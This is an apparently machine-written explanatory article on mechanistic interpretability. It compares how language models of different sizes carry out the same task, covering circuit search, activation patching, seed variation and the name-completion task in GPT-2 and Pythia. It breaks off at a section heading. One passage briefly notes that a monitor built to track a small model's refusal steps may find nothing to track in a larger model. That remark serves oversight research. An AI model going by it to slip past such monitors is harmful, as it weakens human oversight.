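# Same behaviour, different mechanism: how language models of different sizes carry out the same task

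## What it means for two models to do the same thing differently

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. Developers often train one design at several sizes, using nearly the same data and training method, to produce a model family. The Pythia family ranges from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training. It is popular with researchers because its training data and intermediate versions are public. On many tasks, the small models in a family do as well as the large ones. Whether they do these tasks in the same way is a question for mechanistic interpretability, the study of neural networks' internal computations.

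Two models can label film reviews equally accurately but in different ways. Suppose each gets a prompt with a few reviews marked "positive" or "negative", followed by a new review to label. If a researcher swaps the labels in the examples, so that every glowing review is marked "negative", one model may follow the swap and label a new glowing review "negative", while the other still answers "positive". This suggests that the first model's answers depended on how the prompt paired reviews with labels, and the second's on what the label words had meant in training. With the ordinary labels, both methods give the same answer, so an accuracy test could not distinguish the models.

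*Behaviour* is what a model outputs on a defined set of inputs, measured by accuracy or by the probability of an answer. *Mechanism* is the internal computation that produces the behaviour, described by its steps and the parts that carry them out. The definition of behaviour specifies the inputs because the two film-review models behave alike on one set of prompts and differently on another. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that two networks can give the same output while running different algorithms, and that a finite set of test questions does not establish which algorithm a network is running.

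### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and one example can introduce their parts: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The natural next word is "Mary", and quite small models predict it correctly. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) uses this as its standard example of a task that interpretability researchers call indirect object identification.

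The model first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. In this sentence every word can count as one token. Each token becomes a vector, a list of several hundred numbers in a small model and several thousand in a large one, and the vectors then pass through a stack of *layers*. A layer does not overwrite the vector it receives. It adds something to it, and the running total at each token's position is the *residual stream*. If one leaves out a step that rescales the numbers, the vector after layer $\ell$ is

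$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the starting vector and the terms in the sum are whatever the two parts of each layer, attention and MLP, have contributed so far. That the total is a plain sum is very convenient. A researcher can take out a single term, or exchange it for another, and watch what happens further up.

The attention part of a layer consists of several *attention heads*, which move information from one position to another. At each position, a head computes weights over that position and the earlier ones. The weights add up to one and depend on how well a "query" vector at the current position matches a "key" vector at each of these positions. The head then uses the weights to average the "value" vectors from these positions and adds the result to the residual stream. For example, if a head at the final word, "to",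 puts nearly all its weight on "Mary", it moves information about Mary to the position where the model has to produce the next word.

The *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time and does not move information between positions. It expands the vector into a larger space, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back. At the position of "Mary", an MLP might add the information that this is a first name, usually a woman's. Barez and colleagues describe heads as usually routing and combining information across positions, while MLPs transform it and often retrieve facts. There are exceptions to this division. Most circuit studies treat heads and MLPs as their smallest units, and *component* means either one.

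After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability. For the running sentence, researchers usually measure behaviour as the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

### Circuits, and how researchers find them

A *circuit* is a small subset of a model's components and connections that reproduces its behaviour on one task. To check a candidate circuit, Tigges and colleagues replaced the activations (the numbers that components output) in the rest of the model with those from a corrupted sentence in which Mary gives the drink, so that the right answer becomes "John". The circuit is faithful if, on its own, it still favours "Mary". Circuits that pass often contain less than 5% of a model's connections. That study required a circuit to reach 80% of the full model's performance,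 and Barez and colleagues say circuits typically account for 60 to 80% of the variation in behaviour, so a circuit usually leaves out some of the mechanism.

*Ablation* removes a component's contribution, by setting it to zero or to its average, to see what depends on it. If the preference for "Mary" drops sharply when a researcher ablates one head, that head mattered. If the preference doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, because another head may already do the same thing or may take over when the first is removed.

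*Activation patching* is more selective. The researcher runs the model on the corrupted sentence, saves the output of one head, then runs the original sentence with the saved output in place of the head's own. With $M$ standing for the difference between the two logits, the effect of the patch is

$$s = M(\text{original run}) - M(\text{patched run})$$

and a large value means that this head carries information about what differs between the two sentences, namely who gave the drink. (Ablation fits the same formula, with zero or an average as the replacement.)

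A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations, such as whether the giver in the sentence is John. Training it does not change the model. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. The weights define a *linear direction*, a fixed direction in activation space along which the property can be read. A probe's success does not show that the model uses the information. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, and testing those hypotheses with interventions such as patching.

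### Three levels of description

The idea that one system can be described in several ways is older than language models. David Marr, a vision researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applied it to both brains and machines. In *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976), he used the example of the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. A digital computer can carry out this computation serially with the Fast Fourier Transform, and a laser with photographic plates can carry out the same computation optically, all at once. Marr added that the choice between them depends on the equipment available. This point applies fairly well to networks of different sizes, since a larger one has more heads and layers to work with. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) applies a later version of Marr's scheme to current AI and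 separates the question of what problem a system solves from that of what representations and processes it uses.

Two language models that behave alike compute the same thing, at least on the inputs tested, but how they compute it can differ at three levels. The sentence about John and Mary can illustrate each level.

A component-level description lists the heads and MLPs that carry out the task and the layers they are in. An algorithm-level description gives the steps. One algorithm is to find the name that occurs twice, rule it out and copy the other. Another is to find whoever is giving and answer with someone else. The two algorithms agree on every sentence of this pattern, but they differ if Bill gives the drink. No name then occurs twice, so the first algorithm rules nobody out, while the second still excludes Bill. An encoding-level description specifies the form of the intermediate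 results. For example, the network might represent "rule out John" as the name's identity or as its position in the sentence.

Two models can match at one of these levels and differ at another, and Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, deliberately built networks that do. The task was to say whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. One way is to sort the list and compare it with the numbers 1 to 10 in order. Another is to look for duplicates, because ten numbers drawn from ten possibilities with no repeats must include them all. Sun and Toneva wrote six procedures, four that sort and two that count, directly into the weights of transformers, then generated 100 variants of each with different architectures and weights. All 600 networks scored 96% or better, so their accuracy cannot be used to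 tell which ones sort. Even the 100 variants of a single procedure use different components to carry it out. Because the procedures were designed by hand, the experiment shows that such differences are possible, but not how often ordinary training produces them.

The same distinction appears in the debate about universality, the hypothesis that separately trained networks end up alike. Barez and colleagues describe a weak form, in which networks converge on the same algorithms but may encode them differently, and a strong form, in which the encodings converge too. They find that patterns recurring across many models support the weak form. They find less support for the strong form, partly because the usual measures of similarity between representations have proved fragile.

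### Four kinds of change

Going from a small model to a large one, a mechanism can change in four ways that are worth keeping apart.

*Relocation* means that two models carry out the same computation in different attention heads or layers.

In *rebalancing*, both models use the same mechanisms but in different proportions. For example, someone might guess their grocery bill each week partly by adding up prices and partly by remembering last week's total, but rely more on memory this week.

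*Replacement* means that two models use different algorithms for the same task. In the same way, one pupil might sum the numbers from 1 to 100 by adding them one at a time, while another multiplies 50 by 101.

A *change of representation* encodes the same information in a different form, such as writing 12 instead of XII. In a network, the new form might be linear where the old one was not, so that a linear probe succeeds on the new form after failing on the old one. Such a change can also affect later computation, just as long multiplication is easier with 12 than with XII.

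Rebalancing is hard to tell from replacement when one of the mechanisms ends up contributing nothing. Whether two algorithms count as different also depends on how finely one describes them. For example, some of Sun and Toneva's sorting procedures sort upwards and some sort downwards, which makes them one algorithm in a coarse description and two in a finer one. The two researchers tie what they call an interpretation to a chosen level of abstraction for this sort of reason. Anyone claiming replacement therefore needs to specify the level of detail at which the claim holds.

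Differences in where a head sits in a small model and a large one are easy to find, but they are weak evidence of any effect of *scale*, meaning the number of parameters. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, notes that the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect heads with the same number to do the same job in two models. Trott also followed heads that look at the immediately preceding token, across nine training runs of each of four Pythia sizes, each run with a different random seed. Strong heads of this type tended to appear after about 2 billion tokens of training, but their location in the network was far less regular, even between runs of the same size.

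### Small models under study, large models in use

The distinction matters partly for practical reasons. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of research on attention, notes that much of the detailed interpretability work has studied small and mid-sized models on narrow tasks, and that inspecting attention heads one by one becomes infeasible in models of 70 billion parameters or more. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* compares the usual subjects, such as the 2019 model GPT-2 or a toy transformer that does modular addition, to the fruit flies and mice of biology. It warns that methods developed only on such models may fail on others.

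Differences in architecture may also make models hard to compare, perhaps more so than differences in size. In *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026), models in which groups of attention heads share their keys and values had circuits concentrated in one or two heads on all three tasks tested, while models with ordinary attention had circuits spread over tens to hundreds of heads. If architecture matters this much, anyone comparing a small model from one developer with a large one from another may mistake a difference in design for a difference in size, which is a good reason to compare sizes within one family.

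People apply results from small models to large ones, and some defend the practice in general terms. *Position* (2025) proposes requiring frontier laboratories to release small "analog" versions of their models. It argues that findings should carry over because internal representations grow more alike as models scale and capabilities rise smoothly with size. The second reason is not enough to support the conclusion, because accuracy measures behaviour and could rise just as smoothly while one mechanism replaced another. The first reason is more relevant, though large models could grow more like one another without resembling the small ones.

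Tigges and colleagues are cautious about carrying conclusions over from smaller models to larger ones, even though their own results favour it. They say that studying smaller models can "sometimes" inform work on larger ones, and that harder tasks may well show other trends because they allow more possible algorithms. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) used a smaller model's circuit to predict a larger model's, with partial success. The method worked best from the 1-billion to the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, and less well across wider size gaps and in the Qwen2.5 family. A failed prediction is ambiguous, because the larger model may run a different algorithm, or the same one in places the method did not find.

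Whether a larger model has relocated a mechanism or replaced it matters to anyone who wants to act on such findings. Suppose a safety team identifies the steps that lead a small model to refuse a dangerous request, and builds a monitor that tracks those steps. If the large model carries out the same steps in different attention heads, the team has to find those heads, but the monitor will have nothing to track if the large model uses different steps to refuse.

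## How to tell whether two models use the same mechanism

Comparing circuits extracted from a small model and a large one is not, on its own, a reliable way to tell whether the large model has kept the small one's mechanism. A model can contain many circuits that reproduce the same behaviour, and small details of the search determine which one a researcher finds. The two extracted circuits can therefore differ even if the models perform the same computation, or overlap even if they don't.

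### Different circuits for one computation

Researchers mostly find circuits with automatic search. ACDC, a well-known procedure, treats the network as a graph in which each connection, or *edge*, carries the output of one component to a later one. It replaces the signal on an edge with the signal from a corrupted prompt. If the model's output barely changes, ACDC deletes the edge and moves on to the next. The remaining edges make up the circuit. When two routes through the network have the same effect, ACDC can delete either one, and tiny differences in the prompts may determine which one it keeps.

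In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They used a copying task in which the prompt contains unrelated words A B C D, then some distracting words, then A B C again, and the model has to continue with D. The rule is the same for all words, so the researchers could change the words without changing the task. They made four sets of prompts, each using words from a different frequency band, from fairly rare to very common, and a fifth set that mixed all four. They ran ACDC three times on each set, with fresh prompts each time, in five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave them 75 circuits.

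They compared circuits by Jaccard similarity, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no edge in common. In the largest model, the average similarity was 0.366 for circuits from different bands and 0.385 for circuits from the same band. Most of the difference between circuits therefore came from repeating the search, so the low similarity across bands is not good evidence that the model handles rare and common words differently. Only 21 to 27% of the edges found in this model turned up in all three runs on a band, yet across the five models each circuit did about as well on another run's prompts as on its own.

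The researchers then tested whether the edges found for only one band helped that band more than the others. They added these edges to a core of edges common to all five sets and measured the gain in accuracy. The gain on the other sets was 81 to 97% of the gain on the edges' own set, so edges "for rare words" helped with common words nearly as much. They also copied the residual stream at the final position from one prompt into the run on another. In the four larger models, the second run gave the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same band. This second test is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than the 94% suggests, because it worked best near the top of most of the networks, where a model may already have the answer, however it was computed.

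A failure to find different mechanisms means little if the method could not have detected them. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules, where a cue at the start of the prompt determined whether the model should copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. In six of these models, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and answering from the table depended on MLPs. The same search found circuits with an similarity of 0.789 when the rule was the same and 0.211 when it differed, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect a different mechanism, at least when the difference is this clear-cut.

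Shared edges alone can be a misleading basis for comparing models of different sizes. In the same study, the share of edges common to all five sets fell from 65.5% in the smallest model to 15.4% in the largest. But the transfer results suggest that larger models don't develop separate circuits for rare and common words, since the band-specific edges were most interchangeable in the largest model. The overlap likely fell because larger models have more redundant routes, so each search picks a different selection. Pooling models of several sizes can also mislead, because the share of common edges and the relative size of the circuit had a correlation of 0.96 across all five models but an average correlation of 0.01 within a single model.

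### Why overlap is weak evidence too

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, examined the opposite mistake of treating shared components as a sign of a shared mechanism. They studied six tasks, including addition, the name task from the previous section, and science exam questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they kept the 10% of components with the highest importance scores. A task's circuit consisted of the components kept in at least half of the examples.

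They asked two things of each circuit. A *consistent* circuit recurs from one example of a task to the next. A *specific* circuit matters more to its own task than other tasks' circuits do, so ablating it should do more damage to that task than ablating another task's circuit. The answers depended on the size of the units:

| Units | Median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | Extra accuracy lost when the ablated circuit is the task's own |
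|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | 88.6% | 0.7 percentage points |
| Single neurons within MLPs | 3.9% | 29.4 percentage points |

Circuits made of heads and MLPs were consistent across examples but barely specific to the task. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLPs, which probably do general work that every task needs. So if a small and a large model both use the same kinds of heads and MLPs for a task, this may only mean that both use them for every task. Circuits made of neurons were specific to the task but changed from example to example.

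The search method also affects which circuit is found. Li and Subramani repeated their work with a second method of scoring importance. The two methods' circuits for the *same* task had an average similarity of 0.23, lower than the average of 0.56 between the first method's circuits for *different* tasks. If one team studies a small model and another studies a large model with a different method, much of the difference between their circuits could come from the methods.

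### How much models of one size differ

Even with a single method, two separately trained models will differ somewhat, because training starts from random numbers, which are set by a *random seed*. Any claim that scale changed a mechanism therefore needs a baseline measurement of how much models of the same size differ when only the seed changes. If a small and a large model differ no more than two small ones do, the difference is not evidence that scale changed the mechanism.

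This baseline is often missing. In the position paper *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) note that most circuit studies examine a single model, often at a single point in its training. When researchers find a circuit in GPT-2 small, they usually don't know whether it also exists in a larger GPT-2 or in a copy trained with a different random seed.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, measure circuit size with activation patching. They run the model on one input and replace the activations of a few units with those from a second input that has a different right answer. The patch succeeds if the model switches to the second input's answer. Circuit size is the number of units in the smallest set that succeeds more than 90% of the time. A circuit in this sense is narrower than one that reproduces the behaviour on its own, because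 it includes only the units that carry the answer while the rest of the network runs normally.

The first test used 30 recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time. Each network tracked whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. All 30 had the same design, with six hidden units, and were trained the same way. They all reached 100% accuracy, but ten needed two units to carry the answer, nineteen needed three and one needed four. Because networks of the same size varied this much, someone who found two units in one small network and four in one large one could wrongly attribute the difference to size.

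The second test used the name task and six language models with the architecture of GPT-2 small. One was OpenAI's original, and the other five came from a Stanford project that used one training recipe with five seeds. All six were at least 98.9% accurate. The table shows the success rate of the best pair and the best trio among the 14 most influential heads of each model, and the number of those heads needed to pass two thresholds.

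| Model | Best two heads | Best three heads | Heads needed for 90% | Heads needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (OpenAI) | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 | 4 |
| Seed 21 | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 777 | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |

OpenAI's model needs three heads, while the five Stanford models need two. The gap is large, since the best pair of heads in OpenAI's model succeeds less than half the time. The seed may not be the cause, because OpenAI also used different data and a different training procedure. The five Stanford models, which isolate the effect of the seed, agree at the 90% threshold but not at 95%.

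The split shows a weakness of circuit size as a measure. Circuit size is a whole number, so it can only change in jumps, even though the network itself may change little. Seeds 49 and 343 count as two-head models only because their best pairs just exceed 90%. He and colleagues also followed one of the Stanford models through the second half of its training. Its circuit size at the 95% threshold went from two to three and back to two, while its accuracy on the task stayed between 97 and 99%.

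The researchers found a more robust difference in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. The versions with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters all named countries' capitals with almost perfect accuracy. By testing every head and, where necessary, every pair, the researchers established that the 1.5-billion model needs exactly two heads and the 3-billion model three. The 1.5-billion model also needs one head fewer than the 3-billion model at thresholds of 50% and 95%, so the difference is not an accident of the threshold. But the smallest model also needs three heads, so the number does not rise or fall steadily with size. Each size was trained only once, so the difference could be due to the random seed.

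### What an experiment can establish

He and colleagues also worked out which claims about a mechanism an experiment can settle, and how many trials it takes. One such claim might be that two heads are enough to carry the answer in some model. Many conceivable mechanisms would make this claim false. Some would produce data very unlike the real model's, so a few trials would rule them out, but others would produce almost the same data.

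The *information distance* $D^*$ is the average amount of evidence that one trial provides against the falsifier that is hardest to rule out, when the experimenter chooses the best mix of trials. If $D^*$ is zero, no amount of data can certify the claim. If it is positive, the average number of trials $N$ that a reliable test needs satisfies

$$N \ge \frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

where $\alpha$ is the accepted risk of certifying a false claim and the logarithm is the natural one. A risk of 5% makes the numerator about 3.

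Accuracy tests cannot reveal a mechanism, because different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. The researchers built two networks, one with loops and one a simple chain, that give the same outputs for the same inputs after a fixed delay. If an experimenter can only set the input and read that output, the distance $D^*$ is zero, and running more trials does not help tell the networks apart. Recording a single unit inside the network gives odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

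When the distance is positive, halving it roughly quadruples the number of trials needed. If the threshold is 90% and the best set of units succeeds 94% of the time, the formula requires at least 293 trials. If the best set succeeds 91% of the time, the minimum is about 5,200. The researchers' own test needed about four times the minimum in both cases. This difference in distance is why they needed about 94,000 trials to certify that three heads are enough in OpenAI's GPT-2 small, but only about 390 to certify two heads for seed 81.

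Most circuit studies estimate a success rate on a batch of prompts and use it to determine the circuit's size. When He and colleagues tested this method on claims that were false by half a percentage point, it accepted them 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. A reported difference of one head between two models is therefore somewhat doubtful unless the success rates are far from the threshold.

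Even a certified count of parts doesn't establish whether two models use the same mechanism, because a third head in one model may share work that a single head does in the other.

### Five ways in which two mechanisms can correspond

It helps to be specific about what should match. Trott proposes five axes of correspondence between components of different models:

| Axis | Two components correspond if they |
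|---|---|
| Functional | do the same job |
| Developmental | appear at a similar point in training |
| Positional | are in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth |
| Relational | interact with other components in the same way |
| Configurational | occupy a similar region of the space of weights or activations |

Trott considers a functional match necessary for calling two circuits the same, and probably the only kind of match that is. Matches on the other axes strengthen the case. The relocated mechanisms from the previous section match on the functional axis but not on the positional one.

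Trott's study of previous-token heads in Pythia covers the developmental and positional axes. At 16 points in training, Trott measured the average share of each head's attention that went to the preceding token. The strongest such head developed in almost the same way from run to run, with an average correlation between curves of 0.99 for runs of the same size and 0.95 for runs of different sizes. In larger models, this attention began to rise slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak. With nine runs per size, Trott could compare these differences with the ordinary variation between seeds, which did not account for them.

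By contrast, the location of the heads varied even among the smallest models, which have 14 million parameters. The heads tended to form in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others.

Trott selected heads by where they attend and did not test what they contribute to the model's predictions. The study therefore doesn't show whether the heads have the same function, since two heads that both attend to the previous token may process its information differently.

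### Comparing algorithms without describing them

The functional axis is the hardest to test, because a researcher normally has to work out each model's algorithm first. Sun and Toneva propose a way to test whether two models share an algorithm without identifying it.

A model contains many components that do not affect a given task. Altering or removing some of these produces a variant that should still run the same algorithm on that task. To compare models A and B, the researchers make a variant of A and check whether A's activations are closer to the variant's or to B's. They measure closeness by how well a linear transformation can turn one set of activations into the other. They then do the same starting from B, and repeat the procedure with new variants.

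If A and B use different algorithms, each model should nearly always be closer to its own variant. If they share one, B should be as good a match for A as A's own variant is, and the comparison should go either way about half the time. With $p$ for the share of comparisons in which a model is closer to its own variant, the score is

$$1 - |2p - 1|$$

which is 1 when $p$ is one half and 0 when $p$ is 1. Sun and Toneva call this score *congruity*.

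They first checked the score on the hand-built networks that detect repeated numbers by sorting or by counting. It averaged 0.43 among the four sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting procedures. The score therefore seems to take intermediate values for different versions of one broad approach.

The researchers then applied the test to GPT-2 and Pythia models on the name task, where earlier circuit studies had found one algorithm across the Pythia sizes and a somewhat different one in GPT-2. The results matched those studies. The average scores within the two families were 0.73 and 0.92, and the average between them was 0.13. Pythia-2.8B counted as equivalent to Pythia-160M, so a researcher could study the smaller model to understand how the larger one does this task. The researchers could not explain why Pythia-160M scored unusually high with GPT-2 medium, or why Pythia-410M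 did with GPT-2 small.

This result is encouraging, but it does not quite show that the test picks out algorithms. GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in their training data and design, and models from one family might have similar activations for those reasons alone. Each family uses its own algorithm on this task, so the result cannot separate the two explanations. The hand-built networks give some evidence that the test detects algorithms, because networks running the same procedure matched despite different architectures and weights. A harder test would use one family in which the small and large models are known to run different algorithms.

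### A checklist for the cases that follow

Readers can use these conditions to judge how well a study supports its claim that a mechanism changes with scale or stays the same, though few studies meet all of them.

1. Matched behaviour: both models should do the task about equally well on the same inputs. If the small model mostly fails, its circuit may reflect the failure. Pythia-70M got only 30 to 67% of the copying prompts right, and it was the odd one out on several of Bayat Makou and colleagues' measures.
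2. One family: the models should share their data, training method and, as far as possible, their architecture. The researchers should also use the same search method and thresholds on all of them.
3. A seed baseline: the difference between sizes should be larger than the difference between several training runs of one size. Where only one run per size exists, a steady trend across many sizes is better evidence than a contrast between two.
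4. A causal test: the researchers should intervene on the components, by ablation or patching, and see the behaviour change as the proposed mechanism predicts. Attention patterns and successful probes are not enough.
5. A test of the algorithm as well as the parts: there should be inputs on which the candidate algorithms give different answers, or an experiment that shows whether one model's intermediate steps match the other's. A list of heads cannot settle this, and even detailed analysis can leave room for argument, as in the dispute over two proposed algorithms for modular addition, the "Clock" and the "Pizza".

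## Simple language tasks whose mechanism stays the same

The best-documented example of a mechanism that stays the same across model sizes comes from the name task, in which a model completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers worked out the algorithm in one small model and then looked for it in a family of models of several sizes. Their evidence has gaps, but a claim that another mechanism changes with scale should have evidence at least as good.

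### The algorithm in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, described the circuit in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences. They traced the circuit backwards from the output with *path patching*, a form of activation patching that sends a head's altered output only to chosen later components. They found that the circuit detects the repeated name, suppresses it and copies the other one.

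In the first step, *duplicate-token heads* attend from the second "John" to the first and record that the name occurred earlier, and where. Two induction heads, which detect repeated patterns in text, supply the same information in a different way.

The second step happens at the final word, "to", where four *S-inhibition heads* (the S stands for "subject") attend to the second "John" and collect this information. Their output changes the queries of the heads that carry out the third step, so those heads attend less to "John".

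Three *name-mover heads* then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. On average, 59% of their attention goes to "Mary". When the researchers patched the path from the S-inhibition heads, the name-mover heads attended more to the first "John".

The S-inhibition heads pass on which name to avoid and where that name first appeared in the sentence. Wang and colleagues separated these two signals with prompts that reversed one and kept the other. The name's position had more than twice the effect of its identity. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, repeated the experiment on its own prompts with a similar result.

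If the model finds its answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John hands over the milk, and the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated John's name instead, the figure was 0.4%. A model that identified the giver and answered with someone else should not have made these extra errors.

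### The same task across the Pythia family

Tigges and colleagues looked for this algorithm in Pythia models. They measured behaviour in models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters and extracted circuits from those of up to 2.8 billion. Pythia's developers trained every model on 300 billion tokens and saved 154 versions of each along the way, so the researchers could also follow the circuits through training. They used four tasks:

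| Task | Example prompt | Expected continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Name task | When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary |
| Gendered pronoun | So Paul is such a good cook, isn't | he |
| Greater-than | The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17 | a number above 32 |
| Subject-verb agreement | The keys on the cabinet | are |

For each task, model and saved version, the study estimated the importance of every edge in the network. The circuit was the smallest set of top-ranked edges that recovered 80% of the model's performance.

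By the end of training, all the models except the smallest did about equally well on each task. Pythia-70M never learned the name task, so the comparison of algorithms covers only models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, a factor of about 17.

The types of head that carry out these tasks appeared at similar points in training regardless of model size. Name-mover heads, for example, formed after 2 to 8 billion tokens, within the first 3% of training. Beyond a certain size, extra parameters did not speed up learning. The models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters learned the name task more slowly than the mid-sized ones, at about the pace of the model with 160 million.

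To test whether the algorithm stayed the same, the researchers scored each of its three steps. They first used tests from earlier studies to identify heads of the expected types. The score for each step was the share of the total effect that came from these heads. For the second step, for example, they measured how much all earlier heads influenced the name movers, and what share of this influence came from S-inhibition heads.

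The last step scored above 70%, and the other two generally scored above 50%. Once the circuit had formed, the scores stayed fairly level for the rest of training, and they were high in the larger models as well as in Pythia-160M. This is good evidence that the main steps are the same across these sizes.

The heads that carry out the steps did change, even during a single model's training. In Pythia-160M, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model's performance hardly changed.

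The first step also differed slightly. The circuit in Pythia-160M had no duplicate-token heads, whereas those in the larger models did. Since induction heads can supply the same information, this looks more like a shift in how much the model relies on each type of head than a different mechanism.

Circuits tended to contain more components in larger models. The correlation between model size and circuit size was 0.9 for greater-than, 0.72 for both the name task and subject-verb agreement, and 0.6 for gendered pronouns. Each correlation was calculated from only about six models, so the lower ones could be due to chance. Tigges and colleagues think that more heads share each role in a larger model. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) describes the same pattern for induction heads. Pythia-410M had more of them than Pythia-160M, but each was less specialised.

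### One type of head with opposite effects

The clearest difference Tigges and colleagues found was between Pythia and GPT-2, in the heads that lower the probability of a word. Wang and colleagues had noticed two heads in GPT-2 small that consistently lowered the probability of the right answer. They suggested that these heads might make the model's predictions less confident, since training heavily penalises confident mistakes.

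McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, worked out what these heads do in ordinary text. After the phrase "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the network predict "love" again because the word has just occurred. A *copy suppression head* detects this prediction, attends to the earlier "love" and lowers the word's score, which leaves more probability for "war". To test this account, the researchers deleted everything one of the heads did except copy suppression, and what remained preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's output.

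On this account, a copy suppression head hurts GPT-2 small on the name task because the name movers have already made "Mary" the leading prediction and "Mary" occurs earlier in the sentence. The head therefore suppresses "Mary", though not enough to change the answer. In Pythia, both names are already strong predictions before the copy suppression heads act. Tigges and colleagues found that these heads mostly suppress the name that occurs more often, which is "John", so they help Pythia predict "Mary".

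Copy suppression heads therefore follow much the same rule in both families but have opposite effects on the task. Classifying heads only by whether they help or hurt would lead a researcher to conclude that the two families have different components. Their algorithms do differ, because copy suppression helps to exclude "John" in Pythia, while in GPT-2 it only weakens a choice already made. This may partly explain why Sun and Toneva's test for a shared algorithm gave such low scores between GPT-2 and Pythia models.

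It also means that Pythia can favour "Mary" both through the name movers, which rely on the S-inhibition heads, and through the copy suppression heads, which do not. The score for the last step counts both types together, so it would stay the same if a larger model relied more on one and less on the other. Copy suppression did become stronger in some models than in others. The study is therefore stronger evidence that larger models keep the same mechanism than that they rely on each type of head to the same degree.

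### What the circuits could leave out

Tigges and colleagues searched for head types that earlier work had described. A score above 50% shows that these heads account for much of the effect at a step, but up to half of it could come from heads that fit none of the descriptions. Those other heads could implement a second algorithm, which could contribute more in larger models while the scores stayed above 50%.

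The 80% threshold raises a similar problem. Wang and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary model that runs two identical circuits in parallel and needs only one of them to do the task. Either circuit alone reproduces the behaviour perfectly, so a researcher who finds one has no reason to look for the other.

They therefore proposed a test of *completeness*. The researcher removes the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, then compares how much performance drops in each. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, the drops should be equal. Their circuit recovered 87% of GPT-2 small's performance and passed when they removed heads at random or one type at a time. But when they searched for the combinations that produced the largest gap, they found sets whose removal left a difference of up to 3.09 between the model's logit difference and the circuit's. The intact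 model's average logit difference was only 3.56, so the model had ways of doing the task that the circuit did not include.

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5% because *backup name-mover heads* compensated. McDougall and colleagues later estimated that copy suppression accounts for 39% of this compensation. Without the name movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the copy suppression heads suppress it less.

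Tigges and colleagues did not run the completeness test, which takes a lot of computation and is seldom used. They also had only one training run per model size, and separately trained copies of GPT-2 small can differ in how many attention heads carry the answer. The random seed matters less here than it would for a claim that the mechanism changes with size, because it is unlikely to make different algorithms look alike.

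*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) studies the name task without using head types, in three sizes of GPT-2 and in Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5. For each model, the researchers extracted a *core*, a limited set of directions in activation space that carries the information needed for the answer. Intervening on the core reversed the answer in all six models.

The cores also resembled one another. After the researchers removed everything that the task and the sentence template could explain, the strongest shared pattern had a correlation of 0.65 across pairs of models, compared with 0.29 when they shuffled the prompts. This moderate resemblance between representations does not establish that the models take the same steps. The cores differed in how concentrated they were. At the second mention of the repeated name, 13 directions were enough to control the answer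 in GPT-2 small and 64 in GPT-2 medium, but in GPT-2 large that position was not enough on its own.

### Heads that count upwards

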